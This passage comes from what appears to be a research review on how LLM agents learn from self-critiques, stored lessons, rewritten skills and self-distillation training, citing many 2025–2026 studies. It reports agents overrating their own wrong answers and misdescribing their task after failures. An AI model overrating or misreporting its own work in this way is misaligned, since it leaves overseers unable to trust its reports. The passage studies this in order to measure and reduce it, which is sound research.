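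Ozer and colleagues give a better-documented example of what happened in the tomato story. The agent had to write a function called double_the_difference that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, it wrote that the function was supposed to double the difference between the list's elements, and rewrote the whole program to do that. It had apparently guessed the task from the function's name. The example shows how a false account of a task can start, but the printed version covers only one retry, so we can't tell from it how long the false account lasts.

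Multi-Agent Reflexion, an alternative to ordinary Reflexion, uses several critics to diagnose each failure. On HotpotQA, their prompts assign them the roles of verifier, sceptic, logician and creative thinker. They debate for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into a single reflection for the next attempt. With GPT-3.5 in every role, this method scored 47% on HotpotQA and 82.6% on HumanEval, compared with 44% and 76.4% for ordinary Reflexion.

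The HotpotQA gain is three questions, which could easily be luck. On HumanEval, the new method had three trials per problem while the replication of Reflexion had two, so the extra trial may explain some of the larger gain. The debates also took about three times as many calls to the model, and Ozer and colleagues did not give ordinary Reflexion the same number of calls. The critics were all the same model with different instructions, so the experiment tests whether asking for several explanations helps, not whether a critic with different blind spots would.

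A panel of critics can't help much when the outcome signal is wrong. In one of Ozer and colleagues' logs, the agent was asked which brewery has its headquarters in Escondido, California, and answered "Stone Brewing Co." The grader marked this wrong because it accepted only "Stone Brewing". The agent reflected, searched for a different brewery, and by the fifth trial had run out of actions without giving any answer. On another question, it answered "women's interest magazines" five times, and the grader rejected it every time because the reference answer included the word "fortnightly". The agent was right to repeat that answer, but a measure of repetition would have penalized it.

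## Do errors multiply as stored lessons are reused and rewritten?

If an agent stores a wrong critique as a lesson, that lesson can do harm on every later task where the agent reads it. The harm might be limited if each wrong lesson only causes a few failures. But it could grow if the agent bases new lessons on wrong ones, or if repeated editing removes the correct parts of old lessons.

### Agents copy the attempts they retrieve

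The simplest memory contains no lessons, only past tasks and what the agent did. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents with such memories. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans short driving paths, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar past tasks and uses them as examples.

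Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. Some of the resemblance would occur without copying, because similar tasks have similar answers, so they also ran a more direct test in which the driving agent retrieved the same examples but with its own stored paths replaced by correct ones. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. This gap widened over time both when the agent stored every attempt and when a language model chose which attempts to store. When the agent stored only paths close to the correct ones, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

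This is good evidence that an error in one stored attempt can spread to the next. The widening gap is weaker evidence that errors produce more errors. The driving memory began with 180 correct examples, and the agent's own attempts then made up a growing share of what it retrieved. The gap would have widened for that reason even if the agent had made mistakes at a constant rate.

The choice of what to store made a large difference for two of the three agents:

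| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt lowered success by four points on hospital records and eight on driving, each over about 2,000 tasks or more. Even a crude filter, based only on the agent's own signal that it had finished, nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records. The best filter needs only a reliable pass or fail. An agent can therefore use a sparse outcome signal to choose which attempts to keep, even if it can't learn from that signal why the others failed.

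Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting stored attempts that the agent had retrieved at least five times and that had usually led to poor results. Deletion raised success to 42.7% on hospital records, 51.8% on driving and 67.7% on network traffic when results were judged against the correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network traffic, since an unreliable judge discards good records as well as admitting bad ones. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on driving.

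### How a deleted lesson can come back

A written lesson that is wrong can also spread when an agent relearns it from its own later attempts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) introduced the term "error reproduction" for this cycle.

Suppose a household agent stores the rule that opening drawers wastes time. On later tasks, it searches only tables and shelves, and sometimes succeeds. When it reviews its logs for what those successes have in common, it may notice that it opened no drawers and conclude that drawers are best left alone. It would then have written the same rule again, now with several successes to support it, even without seeing the original.

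Deleting the original rule would not break this cycle, because the logs would remain, along with any other rules the agent has derived from them. To remove the error completely, someone would also have to find and delete those rules and keep the affected logs out of future summaries.

Wang and colleagues divide one turn of the cycle into three probabilities:

probability = q × α × η

Here, q is the chance that the logs behind a new lesson include an attempt made with a bad lesson in the prompt. If they do, α is the chance that the new lesson is also bad, and η is the chance that the agent then stores that bad lesson. With illustrative values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.16, so 16 of every 100 new lessons would be bad, come from logs that include such an attempt, and be stored. A filter that halved the chance of storing them would reduce this to 8.

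These values don't show that the old lessons caused the new ones. If lessons written from unaffected logs were also bad half the time, the product would still be 0.16, but the old lessons would have made no difference. The formula also covers only one step, so it can't show that bad lessons become more common over time. Whether they do depends on how many good lessons the agent adds, what it deletes, and whether the three probabilities change. Wang and colleagues say they have not proved that errors inevitably grow.

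### Using a lesson once and discarding it

Their remedy, called Anti-Persistence, is to store only the logs, not the lessons drawn from them. For each task, the agent retrieves attempts at similar tasks. It then reads them as they are, extracts useful actions from the successes, writes a general strategy, or writes warnings based on the failures. Anything it writes is used only for the current task.

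The agent chooses among these options by looking at up to ten similar tasks in its record:

score of an option = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks in the record, and n is the number of those tasks on which the agent used that option. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. The average gives more weight to the most similar and most recent tasks. Each reward is the pass or fail result minus 0.05 for any extra call to the model.

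Wang and colleagues tested this method with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. After ten rounds of training tasks, it solved an average of 59.9% of new tasks. Agents that stored only logs solved 53.5%, those that stored only lessons solved 49.0%, and those that stored both solved 49.3%.

However, an agent with no memory solved only 40.6% of tasks on average. Agents that stored only lessons beat it in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so their lessons still helped overall after ten rounds. Across all memory types, only Llama-4-Scout with both lessons and logs on ScienceWorld did worse than it did without memory. Its success rate declined in the later rounds and ended at 7.2%, compared with 9.4% without memory.

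To isolate the effect of storage, the researchers had agents write guidance the same way and then either keep or discard it. The table also includes results for agents without memory.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Lessons kept | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
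| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the lessons raised success by 3.3 to 28 points. For Llama-4-Scout, keeping them cancelled nearly all the benefit of having a memory. But lessons could lower success without reproducing errors. An agent may read a lesson written for one task while working on another where it doesn't apply, or the lesson may take up space that a better example could have used.

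Another experiment suggests that these direct effects can be large. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen the lessons that Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for WebShop, then added the approved lessons to an Anti-Persistence agent as a fixed set. The agent's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Because the set never changed, its lessons could not lead to new stored lessons. For an agent that stored lessons in the ordinary way, the same kind of screening raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%.

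Wang and colleagues also tested how much the content of a lesson matters. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of matching skills for AppWorld, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 40% of the time with the correct skills, 23% with none and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The agent may have ignored some of the incorrect skills, or it may have already been failing the tasks they would have made it fail. A single run of 30 tasks is too small to show which. The run also involved no new lessons.

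The only direct evidence about how a lesson's ancestry affects it comes from comparing records. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if success was at least five points lower on the test tasks where the agent retrieved it than on the others. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged than lessons that were not. The largest difference in flagging rates was 55 percentage points.

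These data are correlational, and task difficulty could produce the same pattern. An agent retrieves lessons about hard tasks mostly when it faces hard tasks, so even good lessons about them would precede many failures and be flagged. New lessons derived from those tasks would be flagged for the same reason. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group, so the 55-point difference could also be based on very few cases.

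### Testing and scoring lessons before reuse

An agent can test its lessons before keeping them. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that lessons written after single episodes often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors could also accumulate as the agent added lessons one after another, especially if it kept lessons just because they improved the episodes they came from.

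Their method has the agent state when a lesson applies, what to do differently and what result to expect. The agent then tries the lesson on three sets of tasks before storing it. The lesson must help on the tasks it is meant for, cause few failures on tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and do little damage on tasks the agent could already solve. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the agent can narrow it once and test it again. With this method, 3.6% of the updates the agent stored were harmful. The method needs many extra runs and a reliable way to check each one, so it is hard to use when an agent gets a single pass or fail at the end of a long task.

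Without such a check, agents often grade their own work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, report that agents overrated many of their wrong answers and relied most on the ones they had overrated most. The researchers call this the "Echo Gap". They also prove that inflated scores can give wrong memories more influence, first by making the agent retrieve them more often and then by making it trust them more.

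To illustrate the retrieval effect, suppose an agent's memory contains 80 correct answers with a score of 1 and 20 wrong answers. The agent retrieves each answer with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. At T = 0.5, the wrong answers account for 3.3% of retrievals if the agent correctly scores them 0, and 14.4% if it scores them 0.8.

This is a large increase, but it is a one-time effect of the wrong scores. The proof doesn't show that the share of wrong memories keeps rising. Self-graded memory still helped on BIRD, a test of writing database queries, raising accuracy from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%. Accuracy reached 56.9% after Asadolahi and colleagues corrected the scores without using the right answers. They also found that grading with a stronger model was not enough to fix the scores, because its errors still tended to match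 the agent's.

### Thirty rewrites without an outcome

Agents also edit the lessons they already have. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied the extreme case, in which a model rewrites a document without any outcome signal. Six models received skills written by experts and an instruction to find problems and improve them. The models saw no tasks, attempts or judgements. Over 30 rounds, each rewrite replaced the previous version. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

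On SkillsBench, where agents' self-written skills had also lowered performance, the average pass rate with the original expert skills was 40.2%. It was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after 30. Every model ended with a lower pass rate than it started with. The whole comparison was repeated 16 times with GPT-5.6-Luna, and its pass rate fell every time. Even with 16 attempts per task, there were 14 tasks it solved only with the original skills and two it solved only with the rewritten ones.

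The losses accumulated over 30 rewrites, but more and more slowly. Scores fell 7.1 points after the first rewrite, another 3.8 over the next four, and 3.7 over the last 25. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, somewhat below the 81.1% models achieved without a skill.

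### Erosion toward the model's habits

To find out what the models were removing, Guo and colleagues asked each one to write ten skills on every topic without seeing the expert's document. They then divided the original documents into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten versions contained each item's content. If none did, the model was unlikely to write that item by itself.

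After 30 rounds, 23.1% of those items survived, averaged over models and benchmarks, compared with 84.2% of items that appeared in all ten versions. A language model judged which items survived, but a second judge found about the same difference on a sample of 20 tasks.

When the models rewrote stored skills, content they would have written anyway survived much more often than other content. On LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench, five of the models each rewrote every skill in three separate sequences, and this pattern appeared in every sequence. Random copying errors would have removed both kinds of content at similar rates.

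Unfamiliar content also rarely came back. Of the SkillsBench items that a model lost in its first rewrite, 30% of the more familiar ones were present again after 30 rounds, compared with 6% of those the model would not write itself. A model can restore a standard instruction from its general knowledge, but it has no other source for an unusual file path once that is gone from the document. An item unfamiliar to one model was unfamiliar to another 82% of the time, compared with 48% if the models' familiarity with items had been unrelated, so swapping documents between two of the models didn't prevent the loss.

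Guo and colleagues then tested whether the missing content had caused the lower scores. They removed the weakened or altered versions of lost items from the round 30 documents so that these versions would not contradict the restored text. They restored the unfamiliar items in one copy, the other lost items in a second, and both in a third. On SkillsBench, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, restoring the other items recovered 4.4, and restoring both recovered 10.2.

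This shows that the lost content mattered, but the comparison between the two groups is not entirely fair because the published counts imply that the first copy regained about 1.8 times as many items as the second. That could explain most of the difference on SkillsBench. The researchers controlled for this in a deletion test by removing equal numbers of words from the original skills, about a quarter of each on average. Deleting unfamiliar content lowered two models' average pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting other content raised it by 0.6. The test was a single run of 87 tasks per model, so the exact difference is uncertain.

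The clearest result comes from τ²-bench, where an agent serves airline or shop customers according to a written policy. After 30 rewrites of the policy, GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%. Restoring the unfamiliar rules raised it to 48.2%, but restoring the other lost rules left it at 23.2%. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%, then rose to 37.8% with the unfamiliar rules restored and 19.5% with the others. The drop was probably so large because a company's rules can be arbitrary, and a model can't infer a missing refund limit, for example, from general knowledge.

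An agent's own lessons usually contain less expertise than these documents, but they may include facts from the environment. In the mug and lamp example, the useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, desk 1. A model asked to write general advice about finding lamps would not include that. If self-critiques erode in the same way, rewriting would remove observations like this one and keep the guesswork.

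Guo and colleagues also applied this result without rewriting the skills. They marked the unfamiliar items in each original skill and added an instruction to follow them exactly. This raised the average SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points, though some of the gain may have come from the instruction alone.

### Rewriting lessons from correct solutions

An outcome signal doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of loss. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a sudden case, called context collapse. An agent working on AppWorld rewrote its whole playbook after each task. At step 60, the playbook contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without a playbook.

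The researchers present this as a single case study, so it doesn't show how often playbooks collapse. Their alternative, ACE, divides the playbook into numbered entries and records how often the agent found each one helpful or harmful. A language model proposes new entries, and ordinary software adds them to the existing list. This prevents one bad summary from erasing the whole playbook, although playbook quality can still vary between runs. Wrong entries also stay in the list unless something else removes them.

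In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting lessons does harm even when the evidence behind them is good. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then drew lessons from the correct solutions to those 19 and stored them in a memory, which it updated after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. When it instead summarised all the solutions together, it still solved all 19.

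Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved makes a later drop more likely, because some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger experiment, on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, gives a better measure. Without memory, the model's accuracy averaged 58.5% over ten runs. With memory, it was 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth passes, because both scores are for the same set with memory.

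Building a memory in stages also lowered performance when the lessons came from expert demonstrations. On ALFWorld, memories built in batches led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than memories built in one pass from the same demonstrations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that early lessons shape later edits, so small mistakes become part of the material the model summarises next. They also found that models combined unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted lessons too closely to a few examples.

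Stronger models show some of the same decline when they manage their own memories. The researchers gave coding agents full control to inspect, edit and delete what they had stored:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

These falls probably look larger than they are, because the best of many noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one even if the agent's ability hasn't changed. Comparing the last column with the first is fairer. By that comparison, memory harmed two models, made no difference to one, and still helped Claude Sonnet 5 by eight points.

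Keeping the original logs was often as good as writing lessons. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all its past logs in the prompt, and 65% with an ACE playbook of lessons. It completed 76% when it had correct answers while writing the playbook. With GPT-5-mini, a playbook written with correct answers lowered the score from 14% to 10%, while the full logs raised it to 23%. Logs eventually become too long to read, so they can't replace lessons indefinitely.

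Small edits can also damage stored lessons. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for extracting numbers from documents. The rule changed with each new case because the agent could no longer see the cases behind the earlier wording. Other skills accumulated incidental details or lost useful instructions. Linking each rule to its original evidence let the agent separate two rules it had merged, one about omitting units named in the question and the other about keeping currency symbols.

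Stored lessons can also remain useful when reused. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* describes an agent that keeps its lessons in small add-ons to its weights. Across three encounters with the same task, this agent recovered from failures nearly twice as often as one that simply retried. The experiment did not test whether a lesson stays accurate when the agent combines it with others.

### Spreading errors and multiplying errors

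Copying can raise an agent's error rate without making it grow forever. Suppose an agent errs 30% of the time after a correct example and 70% of the time after a wrong one. If each generation of attempts provides the examples for the next, and a share e of them is wrong, the share in the next generation is:

e′ = 0.7e + 0.3(1 − e)

If the memory starts out perfect, the error rate is 30% in the first generation, 42% in the second and 46.8% in the third. Copying makes the agent much worse, but the error rate levels off at 50% because some attempts still succeed after a bad example and some fail after a good one.

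The experiments with corrected driving paths show that agents copy stored errors. There is also strong evidence that repeated rewriting can destroy useful content, since putting the content back restores much of the lost performance. In the 30-round study, this damage slowed as the documents approached what the models would have written unaided. Context collapse was much more abrupt, but the evidence for it comes from one reported case.

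It remains plausible that stored errors produce new ones, and the flagged lessons derive from the earlier lessons one would expect if they did. But direct misuse of old lessons and differences in task difficulty could explain the same results. None of these studies planted a known wrong lesson, deleted it, and then measured how much more often it came back than it arose in an agent that had never seen it.

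## What happens when critiques change the model's weights

If an agent stores a wrong lesson as text, someone can read it and delete it. Training on feedback instead changes the model's weights, so the model acts on the feedback even when the feedback is no longer in its prompt. Shi and colleagues did this by training a model on second attempts that a reflection had improved. Other methods use feedback to decide which parts of a failed attempt the model should become less likely to repeat.

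### Groups in which every attempt ends the same way

Most of these methods are meant to fix a weakness in GRPO, the group-based training described earlier. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage over the group is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38.

In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how strongly one group of G attempts pushes on the model when a share p of them succeeds:

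sum of the advantages, ignoring signs = 2G√(p(1 − p))

With eight attempts, this is 8 when half succeed, 5.3 when one succeeds, and 0 when all of them succeed or all fail.

Groups with identical outcomes are common. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. If it solves a task 95% of the time, all eight succeed with the same probability. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% to 64% of the groups in preliminary ALFWorld runs had identical outcomes. In two later runs, the share rose to about 75% by the end of training, when the model solved many tasks on every attempt.

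Groups with mixed outcomes still leave the credit assignment problem, because GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage.

### A teacher that differs only in what it has read

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) proposed a way around both problems in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026. Distillation normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In their method, SDPO, the model imitates itself after reading feedback:

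1. The model attempts a question without help. In this role, it is the student.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message with the line that crashed and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the feedback includes that solution.
3. The same model receives the question again with the feedback in its prompt. In this role, it is the self-teacher. It doesn't write a new answer. At each position in the student's attempt, it computes how likely each possible next token would be.
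4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences between the two over the whole attempt:

loss = Σₜ KL(student's probabilities at token t ‖ self-teacher's probabilities at token t)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. Training on this loss changes only the student's side of the comparison, because otherwise the model could shrink the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

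Each token's credit compares its probability with and without the feedback:

credit = log [P(token | question, feedback, text so far) / P(token | question, text so far)]

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, ending in `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.8 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1. The plus sign's credit is then log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes it less likely. The credit for `range` would be close to zero because the feedback gives no reason to change it. GRPO would have penalised both tokens for the failed attempt.

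Basic SDPO produces no written critique. Its diagnosis consists only of differences between two sets of probabilities, so no one can read it before it changes the model.

### What SDPO achieved

On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. The model appears to have trained on the same problems it was tested on, and half of the final unit tests were available during training. Both methods had this advantage, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but less fairly with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without such training.

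In a second set of experiments, on science questions and tool use, the environment returned only a score. As feedback, the self-teacher received a successful attempt from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and subject. This version still needs at least one successful attempt, because otherwise the self-teacher has no correct solution to compare with the failed attempt.

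SDPO also depends on how well the model interprets feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small with the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the self-teacher's credit assignment is biased. SDPO pushes the model towards whatever it predicts after reading the feedback, which may be wrong, while GRPO's updates are noisy but on average push towards higher reward.

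In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether credit is assigned to the actual mistake. They used wrong answers to logic puzzles and maths problems in which other models had marked the errors, and compared the self-teacher's reaction just after the first error with its reaction after correct sentences earlier in the same answer. The score is the difference in standard deviations, so zero means that the self-teacher reacted no more strongly after the error than after the correct sentences.

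Qwen3-1.7B scored between −0.17 and 0.14 with the correct solution in its prompt, and between 0.75 and 0.99 with a critique written by GPT-5.2 instead. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes a search, in which the model compares the solution with the attempt line by line. A model can carry out this search by writing a critique, but it doesn't when it only computes token probabilities.

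The model's own critiques helped much less, with scores of 0.16 to 0.25. Only about 20% of them quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error, even though the critic had the correct solution. Olmo-3-32B did better with its own critiques, scoring 0.40 to 0.54. An agent that receives only a failure signal would probably do worse than either.

These tests used reference solutions. The error messages in the programming experiments may show more clearly where the mistake is. SDPO may also be useful without precise credit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the credit over each attempt, which removed all information about where in the attempt it belonged, the method still beat GRPO, though by less than the full version did.

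### Learning when no attempt has succeeded

In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the self-teacher has no successful attempt to read. They sampled one attempt per question, so no other attempt could supply a solution. SDPO's performance fell substantially on a task of labelling items in financial filings. They argue that raw error messages often show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure.

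Their method, RESD, adds written self-critiques. After a failure, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and adds reusable lessons to a playbook. The self-teacher receives the explanation, the playbook, the failed attempt, the feedback and any earlier solution to the same problem. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's, as in SDPO.

The largest gain came on a task where a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs in an unfamiliar language to find a pattern in a string of coloured symbols. The model solved 0.4% of the test problems before training, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% after RESD. With RESD, it passed 77.0% of individual test cases. Removing the written explanations lowered that share to 51.4%, and removing the playbook instead lowered it to 60.7%.

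In one problem, the feedback corrected a critique. The model's program had to accept any string containing blue-red-blue-red, but it rejected strings that began with another colour. After a reflection, the model changed the program to skip such symbols, which created an infinite loop when the string ran out. The next reflection identified the loop, and the following program passed every test. The model had been shown exactly which cases failed, so this doesn't show that a bare "fail" would have been enough.

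RESD also became unstable later in training. On a task that involved simulating bouncing objects, its performance declined after about step 60. The main scores don't show this decline because they come from each run's best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until the model succeeds fairly often, then switching to GRPO.

SDPO can also work with no feedback except the model's own critiques. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a test on science questions in which the model judged its own failed attempts. SDPO averaged 67.5% with Qwen3-1.7B and 74.9% with Qwen3-8B. A variant that also trained the teacher to make better use of the critiques reached 72.0% and 78.1%. These results support training the teacher, but without a GRPO baseline, they don't show how much the critiques themselves added.

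### When the student does not catch up

A self-teacher can perform well without the student learning to do the same. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The self-teacher, which read a successful attempt at the same question, was often more accurate than the student, but the student did not reliably catch up. In two versions of the method, the student's success rate stayed near zero for much of training.

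The student fell into fixed patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. Yang and colleagues call this decoding collapse. The attempts still looked varied, so ordinary measures could miss the problem.

They suggest that the self-teacher behaves as if it had already found the evidence, because its prompt contains a successful search. The student still has to find that evidence, and if it learns to answer with the teacher's confidence, it may skip the search.

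The training signal also became scarcer. The share of attempts that provided a usable signal closely tracked the success rate, largely because the design requires at least one success in a group to supply a demonstration. A student that gets worse has fewer successes to learn from, so a temporary decline can become hard to reverse.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that imitating a better teacher can make a student worse. Suppose a task has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. These probabilities illustrate their argument:

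| | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| Student after a small step | 12% | 54% | 34% | 0.39 |

The teacher is better than the student on average, but it almost never gives the middling answer. SDPO's basic loss therefore pushes the student hard away from that answer, and more of the probability that answer loses goes to the worst answer than to the best one. The student would still improve if the teacher stayed fixed and training continued until the two matched, but this isn't guaranteed when the teacher changes during training.

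Their second proof concerns early decisions whose consequences appear later. SDPO compares the student and teacher one token at a time, given everything the student has already written. If an early choice looks acceptable but leads to trouble later, SDPO penalizes the later tokens instead. In a two-step example, training with this local credit reaches an average reward of 1/3, while training with credit that includes later consequences reaches 2/5. A search agent could easily have this problem, because a poor query may look reasonable until the results come back. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the failures they observed.

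### Keeping the teacher still

The self-teacher is the model itself, so it changes whenever the student does unless the researchers prevent it. One remedy is to freeze it at the start of training. Another is to make it a moving average of the student's past weights:

new teacher = (1 − a) × old teacher + a × current student

With a = 0.01, the teacher needs about 69 updates to cover half the distance to a student that has stopped changing. With a = 0.05, it needs about 14. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds of teacher on the programming problems:

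| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average during training |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the student | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average of the student | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Kept close to the starting model | 50.6% | 45.6% |

The run in which the teacher shared the student's current weights eventually broke down. The other three runs did about equally well, so the important thing seems to be that the teacher's weights don't follow the student's too quickly.

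A frozen teacher and a moving-average teacher also stabilised the search agents, though performance got worse at first. With the moving-average teacher, mean accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 11.4% before training to 20.6%. GRPO reached 34.8% from the same starting model. Yang and colleagues found that adding self-distillation to GRPO interfered with GRPO's learning. A larger outside teacher gave steadier early progress, but adding a successful attempt to its prompt made it less useful. A teacher that changes with the student therefore can't be the only cause of these problems.

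*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review by Robert and Qader (2026), defines collapse as a gradual narrowing of the kinds of reasoning a model can produce, and helps separate its causes. Some of these causes do not involve a self-teacher. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions it rewards more likely, often at the expense of equally good ones, and training on a model's own output can eliminate rare solutions.

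Another cause arises only when the teacher has read the solution. Such a teacher has no need to hesitate, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then learns to hesitate less, although it may need that hesitation to notice mistakes. Robert and Qader conclude that extra information helps only if the student can work it out without the teacher. This condition fits the results on search tasks well, because a search agent can't reconstruct a document it never looked for.

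The narrowing may not show in an average score. In one cited experiment, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed from 83.6% to 78.5%. An agent trained this way does slightly better on its first try but gains less from retrying.

The evidence on forgetting is contradictory. SDPO lowered the programming model's average score on unrelated tests from 43.5% to 42.4%, while GRPO lowered it to 41.8%. Other work in the review found that dense self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO-style training when a model learned several tasks in sequence. The review covers only mathematical reasoning, and nearly all the studies it cites are recent preprints on small models, so its explanation of the search agents' failure is an extrapolation.

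Liu and colleagues made a simpler fix to SDPO, which gives every question about the same weight, however hard it is. They multiplied each question's loss by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, so that training concentrates on questions the model gets right about half the time. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score across five science and tool-use tasks by 3.2 points. The weighting also gives zero weight to groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so the model learns nothing from them, as with GRPO. This did little harm in these experiments, because the feedback was a successful attempt and a group of failures doesn't contain one. It would do serious harm where error messages are the main source of information.

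### FAULT

FAULT, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses written diagnoses again but limits their role. The agent describes its errors, a program checks the descriptions against the log, and the outcomes of many attempts determine how much each type of error matters.

The small model first learns to diagnose its own errors from examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads 2,880 of the untrained agent's ALFWorld attempts and records each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A check rejected 4.6% of the 14,484 entries, all because the quotation did not match the step. The accepted labels form a fixed list of error types. The researchers then train the small model to reproduce these diagnoses and make no further use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

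During reinforcement learning, the small model makes eight attempts at each task and diagnoses each attempt three times, knowing whether the attempt succeeded. The program discards any entry whose quotation does not appear at the cited step. This check prevents invented events from affecting training, but it can't establish that the quoted action was a mistake. In the mug and lamp example, the agent could accurately quote the moment it picked up the mug and still be wrong to blame that action for the failure.

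Outcomes then set a price for each type of error. FAULT compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so a hard task doesn't make every error in it look costly. In the simplest case, one of two attempts succeeded, and their rates of a certain error per step were x₁ and x₂. The model of the outcome is:

P(the first attempt is the one that succeeded) = e^(βx₁) / (e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

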